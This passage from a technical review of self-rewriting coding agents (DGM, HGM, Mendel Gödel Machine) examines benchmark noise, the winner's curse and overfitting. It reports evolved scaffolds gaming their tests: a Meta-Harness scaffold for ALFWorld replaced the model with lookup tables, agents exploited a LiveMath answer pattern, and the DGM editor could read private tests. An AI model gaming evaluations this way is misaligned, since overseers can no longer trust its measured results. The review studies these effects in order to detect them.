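The same 60 tasks both guide the search and measure later success. If B's descendants do well because of a trick that works only with Django's tests, B's clade will still have a high pass rate and a high best score, and this will count as a correct prediction in the correlation. HGM corrects the short-sightedness of judging an agent by its own score, but it still uses the benchmark score as a proxy for what users want.

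### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues justify using CMP with Theorem 1, which states that a program with an oracle for CMP could act exactly as a Gödel machine would. An oracle is an imaginary device that gives the true value of something on request. The theorem assumes, as in the previous section, that only the final agent counts, trials are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget, and each self-modification uses one unit.

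In the proof, the machine is given its current version, the newest child and the remaining budget, and it must keep one of the two agents. It can never go back to an agent it has passed over, so the final agent must belong to the clade of the one it keeps now. The CMP of the agent it keeps is, by definition, the expected performance of that final agent. The machine should therefore keep the agent with the higher CMP, and it keeps the parent if the two are equal.

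These assumptions remove most of what made Schmidhuber's machine difficult. In the invented example from the previous section, installing a search tool was worthwhile because the agent would solve five more tasks while it looked for a better version. If only the final agent counts, those five tasks are worth nothing. Unless the tool also changes what the searcher finds, the two options tie and the machine leaves the tool out. The machine also no longer has to trade off searching for proofs against doing useful work.

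The theorem assumes an oracle that gives an agent's true CMP, which depends on how the rest of the search will go, including how well agents that don't exist yet will modify themselves. The theorem doesn't limit how far a clade's pass rate can be from that value, so the case for using the pass rate as an estimate rests on the correlations. HGM also differs from the machine in the theorem because it keeps an archive and can return to any agent in it. The theorem gives HGM itself no guarantee, though "approximation of the Gödel machine" fairly describes where the idea came from.

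### Results of the search

Wang and colleagues compared HGM, the DGM and SICA directly by starting all three from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 made the changes and the cheaper GPT-5-mini solved the tasks. Each method could run up to 800 tests, where a test is one agent attempting one task. HGM's final agent solved 56.7% of the tasks (34), the DGM's 53.3% (32) and SICA's 50.0% (30). SICA was at a disadvantage because, after 360 tests, its prompts repeatedly became too long for the model to read and it stopped making changes. On Polyglot, where the starting agent solved 20.3% of the tasks, HGM's final agent solved 30.5%, the DGM's 27.1% and SICA's 25.4%.

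HGM solved two more tasks than the DGM, which is slight evidence that clades are the better guide for choosing parents. The difference in computing time is more impressive, since HGM used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and the DGM used 1,231. But HGM also runs edits and tests in parallel and stops testing weak agents early, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of how it chooses parents. In a longer run, with 8,000 tests drawn from all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised a stronger starting agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

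### Separating the editor from the agent it edits

A parent in the DGM or HGM is both the program that makes the change and the program being changed. A clade could therefore be productive because its root is a skilled editor, or just because its root is a scaffold with a lot of room for improvement. Experiments from 2026 separate these two roles.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, applied the same editing procedure to different agents. They assembled four groups of four evolved agents, two groups for coding tasks in a command-line environment and two for customer-service tasks at a bank. The procedure made three children from each agent. They ran parents and children eight times on tasks that had not been used to make the changes. The top scorer's children did not show the largest average gain in any of the four groups.

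This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if score and potential were unrelated, the top scorer would still miss first place in all four groups 32% of the time. The gain is also the children's average score minus the parent's, so a parent that scored high by luck will seem to have children that gained little. A second result avoids this problem because its selection rules used scores from other tasks. On coding, three score-based rules picked the parent with the largest gain 56% to 60% of the time on average, compared with 25% for a random choice, but on the banking tasks they did so only 9% to 18% of the time. Scores may therefore be useful for choosing coding agents to build on, as the DGM assumes, but two groups of four agents are too few to be sure. The parents also did no editing, so the experiment didn't test whether high scorers are better editors.

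*Hyperagents* comes closer to that question. Its agents have one part that solves tasks and another, the meta agent, that rewrites both parts. The researchers evolved these agents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved them to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. At first, the evolved agents and an agent that had never evolved all scored zero on the new tasks. Each then had 50 attempts to produce a better grader, with its meta agent held fixed. The unevolved agent's best result still had a median score of zero, while the evolved agents reached 63% accuracy. Moving only the evolved meta agent produced a 62-point gain, and moving only the task-solving part produced a 10-point gain.

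Agents with identical scores can therefore differ enormously in their capacity to improve, and nearly all the difference here came from the editor. This example is extreme because the agents scored zero for answering in the wrong format, and a benchmark can't rank agents that all score zero. It also comes from a domain other than coding. On Polyglot, letting the agents rewrite their own method of choosing changes brought no clear benefit, as the median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original DGM's.

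The information an editor receives also matters. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's way of choosing parents but changes the evidence behind each edit. In HGM, the editor works from the record of one failed task, and the cause could lie in any part of the scaffold the task required. The Mendel Gödel Machine sometimes adds the same agent's record on a second task, which can reveal a recurring weakness. At other times it adds the record of an agent from another lineage on the same task. If that agent succeeded, the differences between the two records suggest what to change. These records already exist, so the comparisons need no extra tests.

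Each method used the same model, 200 tests and 24 new agents. HGM raised the score on the 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the Mendel version raised it to 78.3%. On the Polyglot sample, HGM went from 50.8% to 77.9% and the Mendel version to 93.2%. Better evidence about failures apparently made the same number of edits more productive, and the parents' coding scores would not have predicted this benefit. Single runs are noisy, however. Without the comparisons between lines, the Mendel version reached only 74.6% on Polyglot, below HGM, although it still had one kind of evidence that HGM lacks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited them to few runs. They also warn that a model stronger at coding but weaker at general reasoning may be worse at improving itself, because it has to work out why an attempt failed before it can write a useful change.

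## How much of a measured gain is luck?

In the comparison of search methods, HGM's final agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's solved 32. Whether this two-task lead is more than luck depends on how much a score varies by chance and how many scores the search chose from.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose an agent attempts n tasks once each and solves task i with probability pᵢ. If it takes the test again, its score will probably change. The standard deviation of these scores, roughly their typical distance from the average, is

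run-to-run error = √(sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

A task adds the most to the sum, 0.25, when the agent solves it half the time, and nothing when the agent always solves it or always fails it.

The tasks themselves may also suit the agent better or worse than the wider set they came from. If someone picks them at random from a much larger set, the typical size of this error is

sampling error = s / √n

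where s is the standard deviation of the agent's success probabilities across the larger set. Repeating the same tasks and averaging the results reduces run-to-run error but leaves sampling error as it was. Only more tasks can reduce sampling error.

This formula understates the error for the DGM, because 60 tasks from Django and Sphinx are not a random sample of software work. But sampling error matters less in a search than in a published result, because every version attempts the same 60 tasks. If those tasks are easy, all the scores are too high by a similar amount and the ranking hardly changes. Run-to-run error affects each version separately, so it can put a worse version ahead of a better one.

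### The best of 80 equal agents

Suppose a search has produced 80 equally good versions of an agent. Each version always solves 14 of the 60 tasks, always fails 26, and has an independent 50% chance of solving each of the other 20. Every version's true solve rate is therefore 24 out of 60, or 40%. The standard deviation of a version's score from run to run is √(20 × 0.25) / 60, or about 3.7 percentage points.

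The search tests each version once and returns the one with the highest score. On average, the winner gets about 15 of its 20 coin flips right instead of 10. Its expected score is about 49%, 9 points above its true score. A report would therefore show a 9-point gain even though no version is better than any other.

Luck averages zero across all 80 versions, but it is positive on average for the version in first place, because good luck helps a version get there. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described it as the optimizer's curse, meaning that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed.

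Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that also covers versions of unequal quality. If the errors are independent and everything follows a bell curve, the winner's score is too high by an expected

κ × e² / √(d² + e²)

where e is the run-to-run error, d is the standard deviation of the versions' true scores, and κ is the expected highest value among that many draws from a standard bell curve. For 80 versions κ is about 2.4. It grows slowly, so with 41 versions, roughly the number that worked in the DGM's SWE-bench run, the overstatement in the example would still be about 8 points.

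The standard deviation of the versions' true scores, d, matters more. With e at 3.7 points, the overstatement among 80 versions is 9 points if d is 0, 6.4 if d is 3.7, and about 3 if d is 10. When versions differ a lot, the one with the highest score is usually the best. The DGM's SWE-bench score rose by 30 points, far more than this kind of luck could produce, so most of that rise is probably a real improvement on those tasks. Luck has more influence late in a search, when the leading versions are a few points apart.

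### How noisy coding benchmarks are

The assumption that a third of the tasks are coin flips is close to what researchers have measured. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. With the same mix of tasks, a 60-task test would be about 2.9 times as noisy, raising the median standard deviation from 1.5 points to 4.3. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so it solved more than a third of the tasks in some attempts but not others.

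Half of these tests used a temperature of zero, a setting that makes the model always choose the likeliest next token (a word or piece of a word). The scores still varied about as much as before. This setting removes all randomness in theory, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause differences. In one pair of runs on a Django task, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that, also at temperature zero, 11.5% of one model's tasks and 12.7% of another's changed between pass and fail in a repeat run. In the example with 20 coin flips, the figure would be 16.7%.

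The noise also depends on the model. In five identical runs reported in *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model always passed 15 of 32 test scenarios, always failed one and had mixed results on the other 16. On *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for building web applications, the standard deviation of grades between runs was 0.004 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The *EvoWeb* figures are rough because they come from three runs each, but they suggest that some recent models are much more consistent than the ones the DGM used.

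The test machines also add noise. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model and scaffold scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with no resource limits than with the recommended limits strictly enforced. Some of the difference came from fewer crashes, which fell from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5%. The rest came from solutions that needed more memory, such as installing large libraries. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the model replies more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure it. Terminal-Bench has since used the same method to recalibrate its time and memory limits for version 4.0.

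Slow replies could greatly affect SICA's scores because it cancels any attempt that reaches 300 seconds. Its SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 53% between two consecutive iterations. If a third of its 50 tasks were coin flips, the difference between two scores would have a standard deviation of less than 6 points, so run-to-run error can't explain a 26-point jump. Either the two versions differed in ability, or something else, such as response times, changed between the tests.

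### What happened to the DGM's gain on Polyglot

The DGM's gain on Polyglot was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark than on the tasks used to select the winner. The gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search (from 14.0% to 38.0%), but only 16.5 points on all 225 tasks (from 14.2% to 30.7%).

The full benchmark includes the 50 selection tasks, so the gain on the remaining tasks may be smaller still. The winner solved 19 of the 50 during the search and 69 of the full 225. If it solved 19 of the 50 again in the full run, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. The same calculation gives 14.3% for the starting agent, so the gain on those 175 tasks would be about 14 points.

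Luck could account for the whole drop from 38.0% to 30.7%. If an agent with a true rate of 30.7% attempts 50 randomly chosen tasks, its score has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, counting both kinds of error. An excess of 7.3 points would be unremarkable even for a single agent, and it is more likely here because the search picked the highest scorer from its archive.

Fitting to the 50 tasks could explain a lower score on the other 175 just as well as luck could. The edits responded to failures on the 50, so they may have fixed weaknesses that those tasks expose more often than the others do. The winner would then solve 38% of the 50 in repeated runs but still do worse on the other 175.

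Under both explanations, the score would be lower on the full benchmark, so one score on each set can't tell them apart. Running the winner several more times on the same 50 tasks would help. If the average fell to about 31%, the excess was run-to-run luck. If it stayed near 38%, the agent is better at those tasks, either because the edits were fitted to them or because the search happened to pick a version suited to them.

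Zhang and colleagues ran three Polyglot searches, which produced a mean score of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These results are good evidence that the method reliably finds high-scoring agents, but not that the scores are accurate. The mean is close to the 38.0% from the selection tasks and well above the 30.7% from the full benchmark, so these are apparently selection-set scores. Each is also the score of the top-scoring agent in its search.

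Winners' scores also vary less than a single agent's score. If someone repeated the search with 80 equal agents many times, the winning scores would be 9 points too high on average, but their standard deviation would be only about 1.6 points, less than half that of a single agent's score. A small spread between repeated searches therefore can't rule out a large overstatement. Repeats are more informative when the results are also tested on held-out tasks, as in *RRSI* (2026), which describes another system for evolving scaffolds. Its developers ran every search twice, and the two results never differed by more than 1.8 points on any set of tasks.

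### How far winners fall when someone retests them

Hu and Tang measured how far scores drop on held-out items, using small language models that rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, classifying bank customers' messages and solving maths problems. Each search used the same selection set for up to 20 generations and accepted any rewrite that raised the score on it. With 16 selection items, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

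Their results were worse when a newer model began with good instructions, which left little room for improvement. In searches with 16 items, the average measured gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Like the DGM's gap on Polyglot, these gaps combine luck with fitting to the selection items. Instructions for small models are also very different from a coding agent's code, though the noise in agents' test runs would, if anything, make the winner's curse larger.

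*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench that is closer to the DGM's situation. The researchers had a model write 100 alternative "skills", pages of advice for a coding agent, and ran each of them 16 times on ten new tasks. Choosing the best skill for each task raised the estimated success rate from 39.7% to 51.6%. They calculated that the same procedure would have given a rate only about 3.4 points lower if all 100 skills had been equally good. Most of the 11.9-point gain was therefore luck, as in the example with 80 equal agents, but some of the skills did help.

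A search would have had trouble finding the better skills. When Zeng and colleagues compared pairs of skills from a second set by running each skill once, the better one won 49.7% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would pick it. Language models that judged the runs did no better.

Winners' scores don't always fall when they are retested. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) covers searches for reward functions, which are formulas that score a learning program's behavior. On fresh random seeds, all three finalists of an evolutionary search scored 0.096 to 0.179 lower (the best had originally scored 0.707), while all three finalists of a purely random search scored 0.022 to 0.108 higher. The winner's curse should lower scores in both cases, so the new seeds were probably easier or harder for reasons unrelated to selection.

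### Testing more, and testing the right agents

The DGM tests versions in stages, so most of the money goes to those that look promising, which makes the leaders' scores more accurate. But the 60 tasks that decide whether a version advances also count toward its score on 200. A version that scored 9 points too high on the 60 keeps 2.7 of those points, even if its luck on the other 140 is neutral. Short early stages can also reject good versions. On Polyglot, a version must solve more than 40% of ten tasks to advance to the set of 50. A version with a 30% chance of solving each task will fail to advance 85% of the time, although 30% is about what the eventual winner scored on the full benchmark.

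Retesting the finalists on fresh runs removes the luck that got them selected. At the DGM's prices, running five finalists three more times on 60 tasks would cost about $5,250, roughly a quarter of the cost of the whole search. In the coin-flip example, averaging three runs would reduce each finalist's error from 3.7 points to 2.2. But if the retest also decides the winner, it is another selection. The best of five equal finalists would still score about 2.5 points too high, so an accurate score requires one more test after the winner is chosen.

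Retesting on the same tasks does not remove any gain that comes from fitting those particular tasks. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) therefore uses three fresh runs on 56 data-science problems that had not been used to generate or choose the changes. For one change to a scaffold, these runs showed an improvement of at least 5.6 points on those problems, with 95% confidence. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from a reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

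Retesting during the search is less clearly useful. Hu and Tang also tried choosing each winner on half of the selection items and accepting it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. With 16 items, this showed no sign of a benefit: these searches ended 1.6 points below the ones that accepted any higher score, with a standard error of 1.2. Splitting a small set leaves even less evidence for each decision. A later section examines another option, formal tests that limit the chance of accepting a useless change.

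Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent on all 500 tasks, and a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Public leaderboards have begun to call for repeated runs, and *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five attempts per task. A search that tests 80 versions can rarely run each one that many times.

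### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Giving two agents the same tasks makes the comparison more precise without requiring more runs, because differences in task difficulty cancel out. Only tasks that exactly one agent solves affect the difference between their scores. Two of the equal agents in the example would get different results on about 10 of the 60 tasks, and the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.3 points. If each had attempted its own random sample of 60 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be 8.9 points.

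The DGM already gets this benefit when its versions attempt the same 60 tasks, but loses some of the benefit when it ranks a score from 60 tasks against one from 200. In HGM, agents that have been tested on only a few tasks may have attempted different ones.

Pairing also can't make a very small difference convincing. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) compared a scaffold that rewrites itself with OpenAI's Codex, using the same model and 655 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Codex solved 59.4% and the self-rewriting scaffold 58.2%. McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't, gave a p-value of 0.40, meaning that equally good agents would show a gap at least this large 40% of the time. By that standard, HGM's lead of two tasks in 60 is very weak evidence about which search is better.

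### Choosing the agent with the best pessimistic estimate

HGM has a special rule for its final choice. From an agent's passes and failures, it calculates a probability distribution for the agent's true success rate, starting from the assumption that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The distribution is

Beta(1 + tests passed, 1 + tests failed)

and HGM returns the agent whose distribution has the highest first percentile. In other words, it ranks each agent by a rate that the agent's true rate exceeds with a probability of 99%. Wang and colleagues call the winner the "best-belief" agent.

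Suppose one agent has passed 8 of 10 tests and another 40 of 60. The first has the higher score, 80% against 67%, but its pessimistic estimate is 43%, while the second agent's is 52%, so HGM returns the second. This helps HGM avoid choosing an agent that did well on a handful of tests and then received no more. HGM also gives more tests to agents that have done well, so a score inflated by early luck tends to fall before the final choice.

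The rule doesn't correct for luck among agents with equal numbers of tests, because their pessimistic estimates rank them in the same order as their raw scores. If HGM had to choose among the 80 equal agents after 60 tests each, it would return the luckiest one, just as the DGM would. The calculation doesn't account for how many agents were competing. When Wang and colleagues compared the three methods, they chose the DGM's and SICA's final agents by plain average scores, so HGM's lead may come partly from this rule as well as from its choice of parents.

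### Why an archive softens the harm of a lucky parent

A lucky score does the most harm in a search that always builds on the top scorer. Suppose a parent that solves 24 of the 60 tasks on average scores 29. One of its children solves 27 on average, again with 20 tasks that are coin flips. The child must score at least 30 to replace its parent, and it has only a 13% chance of doing so. If the parent had scored its average of 24, the child would have had an 87% chance. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in", though their experiments don't establish how much real improvement it prevents.

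The DGM keeps the better child in its archive whatever the parent scored, and its lottery soon corrects for the parent's luck. A parent that scored 29 has a weight of 0.46, compared with 0.27 for a childless agent that scored 24, so the luck makes it 1.7 times as likely to be chosen. After one working child, the parent's weight halves to 0.23, which is below the other agent's. The luck therefore produces about one extra child, which may still be useful.

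HGM instead corrects the parent's score by pooling it with its descendants' results. Each child is tested separately, so the parent's luck doesn't carry over, but any code that suits only the benchmark does. If two children with the same true rate as the parent each solve 24 tasks, the clade's pass rate is 77 out of 180, or 42.8%, which reduces the error from the parent's luck from 8 points to less than 3.

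## Does the search fit itself to a fixed set of tasks?

Repeated runs average out luck, but they can't show whether a scaffold has overfit to the tasks that guided the search. Overfitting usually happens in training, when a model's weights pick up details of the training examples that don't matter elsewhere. The model weights in these coding agents stay fixed, but the search can write such details into the scaffold.

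### How details of the tasks reach the scaffold

Selecting changes by score alone is enough to cause overfitting. Suppose someone writes 20 tips for a coding agent, none of which helps on average across all the tasks the agent might meet. On one set of 60 tasks, ten of the tips each happen to raise the number solved by one, and the other ten each lower it by one. A search tests each tip separately and puts the ten that raised the score into one prompt. If their effects add up, the new version solves ten more of the 60 tasks. This 17-point gain will reappear in every repeat run on those tasks, but the new version is no better than the old one on other tasks.

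Logs carry much more information than scores. Choosing one version out of 80 by score conveys at most log₂ 80 bits, or about 6.3. The log of a single failed task can run to thousands of words, and a model that reads it before proposing a change can respond to any detail in it.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The experiment used Meta-Harness, in which a coding agent rewrites another agent's scaffold after reading its earlier code, scores and logs. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model, rewrote the scaffold of a very small model. The scaffold grew from 66 lines to 503 and succeeded in all 50 games of the selection set. By then it contained a table of likely places for 47 kinds of object and a fixed recipe for each type of chore, and it no longer called the small model.

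### Why the usual error bars fail

Suppose a researcher writes down k versions of an agent before seeing any results, and tests each one on n tasks drawn at random from a larger population. With a probability of at least 95%, every score will be within

√( ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n) )

of that version's true solve rate. On 60 tasks, this is 18 points for a single version and 26 points for 80 versions. The bound is cautious, and typical errors are smaller, but it grows slowly because k appears inside a logarithm.

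In a search, the versions depend on earlier scores, so k must include every version the search could have produced. In the example with 20 tips, the final prompt is one of 2²⁰ possible combinations, about a million, and the bound rises to 38 points. If each of 80 tests can return any score from 0 to 60 and the search uses the exact score, there are 61⁸⁰ possible histories, and the bound guarantees nothing because it exceeds 100 points.

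Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, credit this way of counting to work that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015. Dwork's group also designed a "reusable holdout", a program through which an analyst queries the held-out data. For each question, the program compares the answers from the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. The answers stay accurate for a very large number of questions, even if each question depends on earlier answers, provided that the training and held-out answers disagree only a limited number of times.

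Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder, also in 2015, for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. It shows a new, rounded score only when an entry beats the best so far by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This keeps the best score on the board close to the best entry's true score, even when competitors adapt their entries to the scores they see. After k entries on n examples, the error is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), so halving it takes roughly eight times as many examples.

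Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version that tells the searcher only whether an entry improved on the best so far. With 5,000 examples, 50 entries and no more than seven improvements, the best entry's score is within 4.7 points of its true value, with 95% confidence. For a search with 80 versions, seven improvements and 60 tasks, the same formula gives a margin of 46 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 5,000 tasks, more than twice as many as the full SWE-bench contains. None of these guarantees covers a search that also reads logs from the test tasks, because the formulas don't account for the information in those logs.

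### Why heavily reused test sets have held up

These bounds describe the worst case, and overfitting has been milder in practice. Machine-learning researchers have tuned their methods to the same few test sets for years, and Bertran and colleagues summarise two large studies from 2019 that checked for overfitting. Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models were less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old images largely carried over. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 contests on the competition site Kaggle, where entrants see a public ranking during the contest and a separate test set decides the final one. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

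Bertran and colleagues then tested AI agents that develop machine-learning models. The agents made up to several hundred attempts on each of eight datasets, and the scores that guided them stayed close to the scores on held-out data. A second agent, which received the training data and a description of the first agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens, roughly matched or beat the first agent's result in 38 of 41 cases. Almost everything useful that the first agent had learned therefore fitted into a short phrase, which has little room for details of particular examples. But when the researchers let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one in 38 of 102 cases.

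The most obvious reason for the good record is the size of the sets that guided the agents in these experiments, which held at least 5,000 examples. That reason doesn't apply to self-rewriting agents, since the DGM's main test has 60 tasks.

Other proposed explanations fit self-rewriting agents better. Models submitted to the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes, so testing many of them is statistically like testing a few. The same should hold for a coding agent and its children, which share nearly all their code. Correct answers are also harder to infer from scores when a question has many possible answers, and a coding task has far more possible patches than an image has possible labels. This protection disappears when the search can read the tests.

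Many of the DGM's edits fit in a sentence, such as "try again if the patch is empty", which leaves little room for details of 60 tasks. But a scaffold is a program that can be any length, and the ALFWorld scaffold shows that a search can fill it with tables.

### The private tests in the DGM's prompt

When o1 proposes a change to a DGM agent, it can read the failed task's private tests. Its instructions are to propose a general improvement and to avoid hard-coding details such as file paths. The parent agent gets only o1's written proposal, so the tests can affect the new code only through that text.

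Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could easily score well by hard-coding the solutions. They inspected the logs and the modified agents by hand and found no sign that any agent had memorised particular tests. They also point to gains with other models and benchmarks, discussed in a later section.

This kind of inspection can catch a scaffold that contains an issue number or an expected output, but it is less likely to catch a sensible-looking tool that happens to suit the selection tasks. The function that rejects patches touching only test files may be an example. It counts a file as a test if its path starts with "tests/" or "test_", or ends with "_test.py". Django and Sphinx keep their tests in a top-level folder called "tests", so the rule works on all of the first 60 tasks. Astropy keeps its tests in folders inside the package, such as "astropy/modeling/tests", so the function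 would treat them as source files and accept a patch that changed only tests.

This is weak evidence of overfitting. Many Python projects have a top-level "tests" folder, so the model might have written the same rule without influence from the benchmark. The mistake also does little harm, since the agent had no such check before. But none of the first 60 tasks could have revealed the mistake.

The selection tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and most come from Django. According to the task lists in Zhang and colleagues' appendix, Django supplies all of the first ten tasks, 35 of the 60 and 153 of the 200. Sphinx supplies 25 of the 200 and Astropy 22. An agent that improved by 30 points on Django and not at all elsewhere would therefore gain 23 points on the 200 tasks. The 50 Polyglot tasks cover only 38 different exercises, because some appear in several languages,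 including one called "wordy" that appears in four.

All the SWE-bench scores that Zhang and colleagues report come from these 200 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 300 more, including every task from the nine missing projects. At the DGM's price of $350 for 60 tasks, running both the starting agent and the best agent on those 300 would have cost about $3,500, a sixth of the cost of the search. Without that test, nobody knows how much of the 30-point gain would hold on the remaining tasks.

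### Measured gaps

Results from other systems also don't show whether the search fits itself to a fixed set of tasks. *TransHarness* (2026) points out that SICA selects its versions on a fixed set of tasks, and that Meta-Harness originally used the same Terminal-Bench tasks for both its search and its reported results. Some recent experiments have used separate tasks for each.

Ding and colleagues ran 25 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold-evolving system, and tested the evolved scaffolds on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. Excluding ALFWorld, the gain was smaller on the held-out tasks than on the selection set in 13 of 15 cases, and less than half as large in eight. In four cases, the evolved scaffold did worse on held-out tasks than the original scaffold.

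Two of those four cases were on SWE-bench Verified, where the evolved scaffolds had gained 8.3 and 12.5 points on the selection set. Ding's group had also looked for overfitting directly, by having an AI agent, with a human reviewer, search each evolved scaffold for shortcuts, disable them and measure how far the score fell. In these two cases the group attributed none of the gain to shortcuts. Part of the loss on held-out tasks may have come from the luck described in the previous section. Whatever the cause, a careful reading of the code didn't reveal that the gain would vanish on held-out tasks, so Zhang and colleagues' inspection of the DGM is less reassuring.

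In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for evolving a scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. On the final test, the evolved scaffold gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, did not change the score with GPT-5.4 and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini, and the average stayed at 63.2%. They conclude that the method seems prone to severe overfitting.

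Their other results suggest a simpler explanation. When the same 89 tasks both guided the evolution and measured the outcome, the average success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The search had found little improvement even on its own tasks, so there was little gain to lose on new ones. With 34 test tasks, each worth 2.9 percentage points, the experiment could also have missed a modest real gain.

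Search agents for machine-learning competitions show a gap between validation and test scores, and its cause is easier to test. In MLE-bench, agents enter past Kaggle contests by writing programs that train models. In 2025, Edan Toledo and colleagues found that these agents would win medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they chose their final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. This somewhat overstates the problem, because choosing an entry for its high test score also rewards luck on the test.

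*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the agents were really overfitting. In earlier systems, agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores. The researchers instead fixed one split for the whole search, with 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. They hid the labels of the last two sets from the agents and ran the scoring externally. With self-reported scores, the agents' average percentile rank against human competitors was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With the new procedure, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same interval.

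Choosing the final entry by its score on the 10% that had guided the search worked almost as well as using the untouched 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier decline to noisy and inconsistent scoring, not to memorised data. This is encouraging for searches with a large, hidden and consistently scored selection set. The DGM's scoring is also consistent and outside the agent's control, but its selection set is small and its diagnosing model can read the tests.

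### Three sets of tasks

The standard remedy for the task reuse that Zhou and colleagues warn about is to use separate tasks for constructing changes, selecting versions and reporting results. *StarHarness* (2026) describes a system that does this. The model that proposes changes reads logs from one set of tasks. A second set, hidden from the model, helps to choose among versions, and a third is unused until the final evaluation.

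Using separate tasks for logs, selection and the final test requires more tasks than many benchmarks have. Suppose two agents get different results on 30% of the tasks but are equally good overall. On 60 held-out tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, so a gain would have to be about 14 points to stand out clearly from chance. On 300 tasks, the standard deviation is 3.2 points, and a gain of about 6 would be enough. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which would allow 300 for the final test, 100 for logs and 100 for selection. *HarnessCompass* (2026) evolves a scaffold on 50 randomly chosen Verified tasks and tests it on the other 450. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, too few to split into three sets of useful size.

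The final set costs little to run because only the first and last agents need to attempt it. A hidden selection set costs more because every promising agent has to attempt it. In the DGM, testing 41 working agents on 60 extra tasks would add about $14,000. Running the log tasks only on agents already chosen as parents could save some of this money.

Choosing the final scaffold by its score on a separate validation set helps, but not reliably. When Ding and colleagues did this for Meta-Harness, average held-out performance on SWE-bench Verified was 8.5 points higher than when they chose by score on the selection set. Across all 16 Meta-Harness experiments, however, using the validation set improved the held-out result in ten and worsened it in six. The search still generated its changes from the original tasks, and the validation score can only be used to choose among the resulting versions.

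Held-out tasks also become a less independent test with repeated use. If a research group sees a disappointing final score, adjusts its search and tests again on the same tasks, the scores on those tasks have begun to influence the search. This is one reason to keep some tasks private, as in SWE-bench Pro.

Even an untouched held-out set can fail to reveal overfitting if it shares a quirk with the selection set. Ding and colleagues used 35 questions from LiveMath, a multiple-choice benchmark of advanced mathematics, for selection. In 21 of them, one option stated that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved, and this was always the right answer. All three scaffold-evolving systems found the pattern. The held-out questions had the same pattern, and one evolved agent correctly answered all 53 that included this option but only 22 of the other 71.

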